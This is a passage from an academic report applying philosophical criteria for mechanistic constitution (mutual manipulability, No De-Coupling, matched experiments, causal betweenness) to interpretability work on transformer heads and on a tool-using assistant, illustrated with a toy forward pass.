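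The price list and the line added from it also need separate treatment. Changing the listed price to 57 would change the answer to 2,052, so the answer depends on the list. But the list is a standing condition, because it stays the same whatever the question is. The added line varies with the question, since a question about tables would have brought up a different one. GPT-2's stored position vectors and the step that adds them differ in the same way.

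### Notebooks, pencils and geckos

Philosophers have debated a similar question about people for decades. In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) claim that thinking can take place partly outside the head. One of their examples is Tetris, a video game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape mentally takes about a second, while choosing and pressing the button to rotate it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds. Players press the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers argue that if a process would count as part of thinking when it happens in the head, it should also count when it happens outside.

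Their other main example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. He looks up the address of a museum and goes there, just as Inga does after recalling it. Clark and Chalmers conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he looked it up. They point to four features of the notebook: Otto consults it constantly, has easy access to it, automatically trusts what he finds, and accepted the information when he wrote it down. They are unsure whether the last feature is necessary.

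These two examples support different claims. Otto's belief while the notebook is in his pocket is a standing state, like a model's capacity to answer questions. Turning a shape on a screen is a process with a beginning and an end, so it is much closer to the assistant's use of a calculator.

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Adams and Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", arguing that a thing may interact closely and reliably with a thinker without being part of the thinking. They compare this to a nerve's release of neurotransmitter, which is tightly coupled to the muscle contraction it causes but isn't part of the contraction. They say we first need to know what makes a process cognitive, and propose that it must involve states whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't derive from convention.

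We can classify the calculator without deciding what counts as cognitive, because the phenomenon is answering a question about chairs, whether or not that is thinking. But it is still a fallacy to infer that the calculator is part of the answering just because the answer depends on it. The nerve example, though, is convincing mainly because we already agree where a contraction begins. If the phenomenon were a whole reflex, from a tap on the knee to the kick, it would include the release of neurotransmitter.

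In *How to demarcate the boundaries of cognition*, Kaplan (2012) tries to settle the dispute by experiment, using Craver's mutual manipulability test. The test requires that changing either the candidate part or the behaviour changes the other. A gecko climbs using weak forces between millions of tiny foot-hairs and the surface. Altering the surface can strengthen the gecko's grip, but climbing doesn't alter the surface, so Kaplan classes the surface as background. A tuna makes swirls in the water with its tail and uses them to swim faster. The swirls pass the test in both directions, but ocean currents fail because the tuna can't change them. Otto's notebook provisionally passes too, since Otto would rewrite it as he used it.

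For the assistant, the test gives:

| Candidate | Does changing it change the answer? | Does asking a different question change it? |
|---|---|---|
| the written steps | yes, if the model uses them | yes |
| the calculator's result | yes | yes |
| the line added to the prompt | yes | yes |
| the price list | yes | no |

These verdicts seem sensible, but the last one goes further than Kaplan's own account of the test allows. Kaplan says that passing the test is *sufficient* for being a component, but warns that failing it doesn't show that something isn't one, so the test can't exclude the price list or the gecko's climbing surface. Baumgartner and Casini make the same point about Craver and colleagues' newer test, which is also only sufficient. Such a test is biased towards extended cognition, because it can show that an outside object is a constituent but can never rule one out. They criticise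 Gillett, Whyte and colleagues' *Defending the use of the mutual manipulability criterion* (2022), among others, on these grounds.

Baumgartner and Wilutzky, in *Is it possible to experimentally determine the extension of cognition?*, find a deeper problem. Because Craver's full criterion includes a part-whole clause, anyone who applies it must already know the phenomenon's boundaries. They discuss an experiment in which people copied a pattern of coloured blocks on a screen, repeatedly glancing back at it. According to Kaplan, people took about three times as long when they had to keep their eyes still. The measurements would be the same whether the eye movements were a part of the matching that this restriction changed or an outside cause that it removed.

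The assistant's case is ambiguous in the same way. We can describe the calculator as part of one continuous process, or the model as doing two separate pieces of work, with 1,692 as an input to the second. Changing 282 to 292 gives 1,702 under either description.

### When to widen the phenomenon

Since the experiments leave the boundary open, someone who wants the calculator to count can widen the phenomenon until it does. The covering clause at least constrains this, because the mechanism must then include outside factors, as Harbecke says of learning that extends outside the rat. Suppose the assistant takes eight seconds to answer, and for two of them the calculator is working while the model waits. If the phenomenon is the whole eight seconds, the mechanism has to cover those two as well, so it must include both the calculator and the software that passes numbers back and forth, even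 if the software is less interesting.

Widening also changes whose behaviour we are explaining. The calculator can be a constituent of the *assistant's* answering, where the assistant consists of the model, the calculator and the software between them. It is still not a constituent of anything the model does by itself, so the result doesn't support claims about the model's own arithmetic.

We have good reason to widen the phenomenon when the narrower one leaves out part of what we wanted to explain. Baumgartner and Wilutzky think these boundaries have to rest on pragmatic grounds, such as explanatory power and the ability to predict new results. If the phenomenon begins when the calculator replies, we can explain only how the model copied a number. To explain how the assistant got the price right, we have to begin with the question. The wider account also lets us predict that a mistake in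 the written steps will carry over into the answer on other orders, and we can test this.

This reason doesn't justify widening the phenomenon without limit. The clerk who entered 47 euros last month also helps explain why the answer was 1,692. But if the phenomenon began with the clerk, it would include a month when nothing specific to this order happened. We asked how the assistant answers a customer, so the clerk's typing is a cause of that process rather than part of it.

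With a KV cache, the reason to extend the phenomenon from the last pass to the whole prompt is that scheduling shouldn't affect what counts as a constituent. This reason applies equally to every head. A researcher might instead extend the phenomenon only back to the eleventh pass, where head 0.1 acts, and her only reason for stopping there would be to keep that head as a constituent. She would then leave out the layer-5 key for "went", which comes from the sixth pass, although it stands in the same relation to the answer as head 0.1's output does.

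Mistakes are also a useful test. Suppose a company says that its model is good at arithmetic and counts the calculator as part of the model's reasoning. Then the calculator wrongly returns 1,629, a customer gets the wrong price, and the company says that the model reasoned correctly from bad input. The company has switched from the wide phenomenon, which includes the calculator, to the narrow one, which excludes it, only for the wrong answer.

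## Criteria that keep, change or drop the part-whole requirement

Two researchers can agree on every ablation result and still disagree about whether an attention head is part of a process, because they draw the boundary of the process in different places. They could turn to other criteria for constitution that philosophers have proposed, but philosophers disagree about whether a constituent has to be part of the phenomenon.

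The toy pass from earlier is small enough to test all the criteria on. Its input is 0 or 1. In layer 1, heads A and D both copy the input. In layer 2, head B copies A, and nothing reads D. The score is A + 3B − 2, where −2 is a bias, and the answer is positive if the score is above 0. A is an upstream head, B is a last-layer head and D is an unread head.

### Changing the part and changing the whole

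Craver's mutual manipulability account, from 2007, keeps parthood and adds two kinds of intervention. A component's activity is constitutively relevant to what a system does if

- the component is part of the system,
- some intervention on the component's activity changes what the system does, and
- some intervention on what the system does changes the component's activity.

Baumgartner and Gebharter, in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, apply this to the Mimosa, a plant that moves its leaves when touched. Potassium ions leave certain cells, the pressure in those cells drops, and their tissue collapses. A researcher can block the potassium channels to see whether the movement changes, and touch the plant to see whether the ions move. If both effects occur, the release of ions is part of how the plant moves.

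Head A meets the criterion in the same way. Switching it off changes the score, and changing the input from 1 to 0 changes how the forward pass runs and switches A off.

It is less clear what the account excludes. Craver wrote that a component is irrelevant if *neither* kind of intervention has an effect. Craver and colleagues later took this to mean that the case is undecided if only one kind does. But as Baumgartner and Casini point out, Craver's book excludes such components. Blood flow in the brain rises during a mental task, but preventing the rise doesn't stop the person from performing the task, so Craver doesn't count the rise as part of the mechanism. He also treats the beating heart as a background condition when someone completes words, although nobody could complete words without a beating heart.

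This matters for half of the toy pass. D responds to the input, but switching it off changes nothing, as with blood flow. Changing the bias changes the score, but the bias doesn't respond to the input. The 2007 practice excludes both D and the bias, while the later reading leaves them undecided.

### Why nobody can change only the whole

Craver took his notion of an intervention from the philosopher James Woodward's theory of causation. An ideal intervention to test whether one thing affects another must not affect the second by a route that bypasses the first. If a drug lowers blood pressure and also relieves headaches directly, we can't find out whether blood pressure affects headaches by giving people the drug.

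Baumgartner and Gebharter argue that nobody can intervene on a whole in this way to see how it affects its parts. The plant's movement *supervenes* on its constituents, meaning that it can't change unless one of them changes too. So whatever changes the movement also changes a constituent. It can't do this *through* the movement, because the whole and the part overlap and neither causes the other. It must therefore change the constituent by a separate route, which an ideal intervention must not do. They call an intervention that does this "fat-handed".

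In the toy pass, a researcher who changes the input changes A directly. She can't be changing A through the whole process, because that process includes layer 2, which hasn't run yet when A changes.

Read literally, then, Craver's account implies that no mechanism has any constituents. Woodward later relaxed his definition so that an intervention on a whole may also change whatever the whole supervenes on. This makes the test usable, but Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), argue that its results are then ambiguous. If touching the plant changes both the movement and the ions, the ions may constitute the movement, or the touch may simply have two effects. A good enough experiment can usually decide between rival causal models, but no single experiment can decide between these two explanations, because every experiment that changes both levels is fat-handed.

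Craver and Bechtel had already suggested a way to describe such cases without causation between levels. On their view, an apparent effect of a whole on its part combines a causal relation within one level with a constitutive relation between levels. This description is reasonable once we know what constitutes what, but it doesn't give us a way to find that out.

### Coupling that nobody can break

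Baumgartner and Casini make the impossibility of an ideal intervention part of their definition. Their No De-Coupling theory counts a component's activity as a constituent exactly when it belongs to some set that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood:** whenever the activities in the set occur, they lie within the space and time of the phenomenon.
- **Coupling:** every cause of the phenomenon among the factors under study is also a cause of at least one activity in the set, by a separate route.
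- **Minimality:** removing any activity from the set would break the coupling.
- **No De-Coupling:** the coupling survives however many further causes researchers add to the study.

Their example is a cruising car. The constituents are the running engine, the transmission of momentum to the axle, and the turning wheels. The car also has air conditioning, which the engine drives, and an ashtray. Stopping the engine stops both the car and the air conditioning, and an accident may stop the car and dent the ashtray. But those events also change the engine, so the coupling holds without the air conditioning and the ashtray in the set, and minimality excludes both.

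To apply the theory, researchers look for a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing anything in the set. Finding one is enough to reject the set. If repeated searches fail, they can infer constitution as the best explanation, because a model with only common causes doesn't explain why every search fails. The conclusion remains open to revision.

The theory needs Parthood because things outside a phenomenon can also be coupled to it. Suppose monitoring software copies the outputs of heads A and B to a file on another computer. As long as the copying works, anything that changes the process in the two heads also changes the file. Parthood excludes the file, so we don't have to find a case where the copying fails. Baumgartner and Casini also use Parthood to support their claim that constitution isn't causation, since most philosophers think causes and effects don't overlap.

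*A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms*, a blog post, applies Baumgartner and Casini's criticism of Craver to their own account. A whole and its part are not fully distinct, so a cause may not be able to affect them by two separate routes. Baumgartner and Casini reply that the routes differ as long as the whole and the part are not identical. This assumption is a weak point because their argument against mutual manipulability also relies on it. Anyone who rejects it saves Craver's account from their objection but also has to give up their alternative.

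The theory has some support from scientific practice. *Constitutive relevance in interlevel experiments* compares it with research on memory and long-term potentiation. Baumgartner and Casini cite the paper as evidence that their theory describes such research more accurately than Craver's does.

When the theory is applied to a forward pass, the result depends on what we take as the phenomenon. If the phenomenon is the score, a researcher can overwrite it after both heads have finished. This changes the phenomenon without changing either head, so the coupling breaks and neither head is a constituent. This result is correct because the heads come before the score. To ask whether the heads are constituents, we have to take the process that builds up the score as the phenomenon.

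Whether A is a constituent then depends on how finely we describe the process. Suppose a researcher switches A off and sets B back to 1, so that the score is 1 instead of 2. If we describe the process only as building up a positive score, the process hasn't changed. Every change in the process then comes with a change in B, so B by itself is coupled to the process and Minimality excludes A. If our description includes the size of the score, the process has changed although B hasn't, and the set needs both heads. The car example seems to have the same problem, since it is hard to change how a car cruises without changing how its wheels turn.

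### Changing one activity at a time

Baumgartner, Casini and Krickel (2020), in *Horizontal Surgicality and Mechanistic Constitution*, look for a test that needs only one experiment. They accept that an intervention on a mechanism changes both the whole and a part, but require it to act directly on at most one activity at each lower level and to change the whole and the part at the same time. If the activity is a part of the phenomenon in space and time, such an intervention shows that it is a constituent.

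One example is an amplifier with two transistors in series, whose gain is the sum of the transistors' gains. If these are 20 and 10 decibels, the total is 30, and lowering the first to 15 lowers the total to 25. The amplifier also has heat sinks, which are parts of it but don't contribute to the gain.

Kistler argues that this test doesn't suit most biological mechanisms, for three reasons:

- Many mechanisms are causal chains. An intervention on the whole has to start with its first stage, so it acts directly on the first activity and only indirectly on later ones. The test can then identify only the first link.
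- Activities often run in parallel. Several of a roundworm's nerve cells respond at once to a harsh touch, so the touch acts directly on more than one activity at the same level.
- Experimenters usually change one thing and measure another slightly later. They don't look for two simultaneous effects of one intervention.

The objection about parallel activities is weaker for a transformer. Changing the prompt affects many heads at once, but a researcher can also patch a single head in any layer without changing the others in that layer. The objection about timing still applies. If she switches A off in layer 1 and then reads the answer, she has measured a later effect of A. To say that the whole process changed at the same moment as A, she has to assume that A's activity is part of the process, which is what she wanted to test.

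### Matched experiments

Craver and colleagues gave up parthood as a separate condition in 2021. They now require three experiments, which in the case of the roundworm that backs away from a touch would be these:

- **Blocking:** touch the worm's head while preventing a particular nerve cell from firing. The worm responds differently or not at all.
- **Stimulating:** make the cell fire artificially. The worm backs away.
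- **Observing:** touch the worm's head. The cell fires and the worm backs away.

They add a matching condition, which requires the activity that the researcher blocks or produces to be of the same kind as the activity she observes in the ordinary response, and in an overlapping range. If a touch makes the cell fire in bursts, for example, a steady train of 80 artificial pulses a second doesn't match. Extreme stimulation can kill the cell, which a touch with a hair never does.

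This condition is useful for work on language models because adding a vector ten times its usual size, or setting an output to zero, may change a prediction by a route the model does not normally use. Patching in an output from another ordinary prompt is more likely to meet the condition.

In the toy pass, A and B meet all the requirements. When the input is 1, blocking either one turns the answer negative, and when the input is 0, stimulating either one turns it positive. D fails because blocking it has no effect, and the bias fails because it doesn't respond to the input.

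Neither failure proves that the component isn't a constituent, because the criterion is only a sufficient condition. Craver and colleagues point out that removing one kidney may have no visible effect, although both normally contribute. A transformer head with a backup can fail the criterion for the same reason. No De-Coupling, by contrast, counts both kidneys as constituents, because each belongs to some minimal set, though possibly not the same one.

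In *Manipulationist New Mechanism*, Aizawa (2025) objects that the criterion leaves no role for experiments that stay on one level. The physiologists Hodgkin and Huxley set the voltage across a nerve fibre's membrane, measured the current, and inferred a flow of sodium ions that they hadn't measured. Scientists often combine such evidence with experiments on the parts. Interpretability researchers can make a similar inference by varying the prompt, comparing the answers, and working out what kind of internal process would explain the pattern. Craver and colleagues can accept this evidence because the matched experiments are a sufficient condition, not a necessary one, but their criterion gives no guidance on how much it should count.

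### Three readings of "between"

Craver and colleagues treat the experiments only as evidence that an activity is a constituent. In their view, it is a constituent because it lies causally between the phenomenon's input and its output. Baumgartner and Casini find three ways to understand this condition and think none fits the experiments.

On the path reading, a constituent lies on a route along which the input can affect the output. Observing the component's response shows that the input affects it, and blocking or stimulating the component shows that it affects the output. Observation and one of the other two experiments are therefore enough, and the matching condition is unnecessary.

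On the process reading, the influence must pass all the way through the component in some circumstances. This can give a different result from a reading that requires only that each link exist. For example, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain level causes hair growth. If the drug can't lower testosterone that far, both links exist but the drug never causes hair growth by this route.

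The matched experiments can't rule out such a case. Baumgartner and Casini prove this with an abstract example, which we can restate for a head H and a second head W that always copies the input. How H behaves depends on the type of prompt:

| Type of prompt | When H is on | When the answer is positive |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when H and W are both on |
| 2 | only if the researcher switches it on | when H is on |
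| 3 | when the input is on | when W is on |

Suppose the researcher blocks H on a type 1 prompt with the input on, and the answer turns negative. She stimulates H on a type 2 prompt, and the answer turns positive. On a type 3 prompt, she turns the input on and sees that H comes on and the answer is positive. H takes the same values throughout, so the experiments match. But the input never affects the answer through H, because the input doesn't affect H on the first two types of prompt and H doesn't affect the answer on the third.

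This could easily happen in a study that pools results from different prompt templates. Researchers can avoid it by running all the experiments on the same prompts. They can also hold W fixed and check whether changing the input still changes the answer.

The modulation reading also includes anything that changes how the input affects the output, such as a bicycle's bottom bracket. It would include the toy pass's bias too, but it includes gravity as well as the bracket.

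### Whether constitution is just causation

Craver and colleagues say that constitutive relevance amounts to "a kind of causal mediation". A component mediates if the input affects the output at least partly through it. In the toy pass, changing the input from 0 to 1 raises the score by 4, of which 1 comes from A's own term in the sum, 3 come through B, which copies A, and none comes through D. We can use these numbers to describe what each head does without also claiming that any head constitutes anything.

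Şerban (2026), in *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, concludes that the 2021 account reduces constitution to causal mediation. Her main case is research on the action potential, where she argues that experiments satisfying the matched-experiments criterion establish mediation and needn't be interpreted as showing constitution. She considers three defences of a separate constitutive relation: that there are two types of constitution, that constitutive explanations have their own value, and that mechanisms have levels. She thinks all three fail once constitution is identified with causal betweenness. She doesn't think this undermines research on mechanisms, whose success she attributes to good methods for studying causes at several scales.

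Baumgartner and Casini reach a similar conclusion but treat it as an objection to the account. If the phenomenon is a relation between input and output, the matched experiments change only the input or a component, never the phenomenon. One would have to rewire the worm's brain to change how it responds to touch, or alter a language model's weights to change how it responds to prompts.

Many interpretability researchers should find Şerban's conclusion easy to accept, because the strictest sense of "mechanistic" in their field is already causal. Some researchers also require an explanation to give the complete causal pathway from input to output, which is close to the path reading of betweenness. The main difference is that completeness applies to the whole explanation, while betweenness applies to each component separately.

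The causal definition still requires a boundary. Head 0.1 of GPT-2 small is a mediator if the researcher takes the prompt as the input, but an outside cause if she takes a later layer's residual stream as the input. She has to defend this choice of endpoints just as she would a choice of region.

Leuridan argued in 2012 that constitution is a special form of causation. In Woodward's theory, X causes Y if an ideal intervention on X changes Y. So if we could change a part by intervening on the whole, and the whole by intervening on the part, each would cause the other. Baumgartner and Gebharter call this a powerful argument. Most philosophers of mechanisms reject its conclusion, objecting that a part isn't independent of its whole and that the two change at the same time, whereas a cause comes before its effect.

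Kistler thinks the appeal to independence is weaker than it looks. In classical mereology, the sum of some atoms exists whenever the atoms do, but a molecule also needs bonds between them. He concludes that the atoms aren't parts of the molecule in the sense relevant to Lewis's ban on overlapping causes and effects. The ban might then allow a component to cause what its mechanism does. This argument doesn't help someone who follows Harbecke in treating activities as regions, because two regions either overlap or they don't.

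Leuridan and Lodewyckx, in a 2020 paper that Kistler mentions, challenge the appeal to timing by proposing that constitution takes time. This suits a forward pass, where an upstream head finishes long before the process it belongs to does. But a word in the prompt also comes earlier and affects the outcome, so anyone who accepts the proposal needs something other than timing to distinguish the head from the word, and parthood is the obvious candidate.

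### Putting the levels back

Kistler's main objection to betweenness is that it leaves only one level. Suppose a process runs through heads 8.6 and 9.9. Each head is a process with an input and an output, so we can replace it with its internal steps, such as computing attention weights and moving information. We can then replace those steps with individual multiplications, and so on. This leaves a single chain of the smallest steps, in which "head 9.9" is just a convenient name for one stretch.

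He thinks this conflicts with scientific practice, because biologists touch and observe whole worms as well as their smallest parts. Interpretability researchers likewise ablate whole heads. A defender of betweenness could reply that we need only a name for a stretch of a chain, but would then have to give up the claim that the account explains how mechanisms have levels.

Kistler's own proposal has two steps. The researcher first studies each component with interventions and measurements suited to its size. For example, she touches the worm's head with an instrument of about the same size and records from a single nerve cell with an electrode. She has to show that the cell responds to the touch, affects the worm's movement, and carries the influence from one to the other. She then checks that the cell lies inside the worm and fires between the touch and the response. If so, she can add a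 constitutive relation to her model. Kistler takes the experiments from the 2021 account and restores the requirement of inclusion in space and time. Unlike Craver and colleagues, he treats passing the experiments as both necessary and sufficient, so his test can rule out candidate components.

### Four components under seven criteria

The original examples for these criteria are worms, cars and plants, so the verdicts below are this report's applications of the definitions to the toy pass. The phenomenon is the process that builds up the score. For mutual manipulability, changing the input counts as intervening on the whole, because otherwise no component could meet the criterion. Leuridan's argument has no row because it changes what mutual manipulability shows, not which components meet it.

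| Criterion | A, upstream | B, last layer | Bias | D, unread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inclusion, with non-redundancy tested layer by layer | yes: inside, and the answer depends on it | yes: inside, and the answer depends on it | no: background while the weights are fixed | no: inside but redundant |
| Mutual manipulability, relaxed | yes: passes in both directions | yes: passes in both directions | no on the 2007 usage, undecided on the later one: doesn't respond to the input | no on the 2007 usage, undecided on the later one: doesn't affect the score |
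| No De-Coupling | only if the size of the score counts | yes: the coupling breaks without it | no: shares no causes with the process while the weights are fixed | no: the coupling holds without it |
| Changing one activity at a time | yes, if the process counts as changed as soon as A changes | yes, on the same assumption | not shown: nothing changes it while the weights are fixed | not shown: changing it leaves the process as it was |
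| Kistler's two steps | yes: inside the model and on the route | yes: inside the model and on the route | no: doesn't respond to the input | no: doesn't affect the answer |
| Matched experiments | yes: passes all of them | yes: passes all of them | not shown: doesn't respond to the input | not shown: blocking it has no effect |
| Causal betweenness | yes: on the route | yes: on the route | only on the modulation reading | no: leads nowhere |

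All seven criteria count B as a constituent. Nearly all count A as one too, and the exception depends on how we describe the phenomenon. So changing criteria probably won't settle a dispute about whether an upstream head is a constituent. The researchers should first check whether they mean the same phenomenon.

The criteria disagree more about the bias. Several of their verdicts depend on the assumption that nobody edits the weights. If a researcher counts edits to the bias among the causes of the process, No De-Coupling requires the set to include the bias, because editing it changes the score without changing either head.

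Suppose someone publishes a circuit that includes D. Under the matched experiments, we can say only that she hasn't shown that D belongs, not that it doesn't. Baumgartner and Casini think this is a serious drawback, because a good explanation should name all the constituents and nothing else. But the drawback comes from using a merely sufficient condition, not from dropping parthood, since betweenness has no parthood condition either and still excludes D.

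### What dropping parthood costs

Within a single forward pass, we lose little by dropping the part-whole requirement, since every activation that carries influence from the prompt to the logits is already inside the model. Dropping it also lets us study processes that don't belong to any one object.

The problem is worse when the causal path runs outside the model. The calculator used by the shop's assistant lies causally between the customer's question and the answer, so the betweenness criterion counts it as a constituent of the answering.

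If we want to know only what the model contributes, a part-whole requirement can exclude the calculator by requiring every constituent to be part of the model. Choosing different endpoints can't do this, because the model acts both before and after the calculation, so any endpoints that include both parts of its work also include the calculator. We could study the two parts as separate phenomena, but then we would no longer be explaining the answer as one process.
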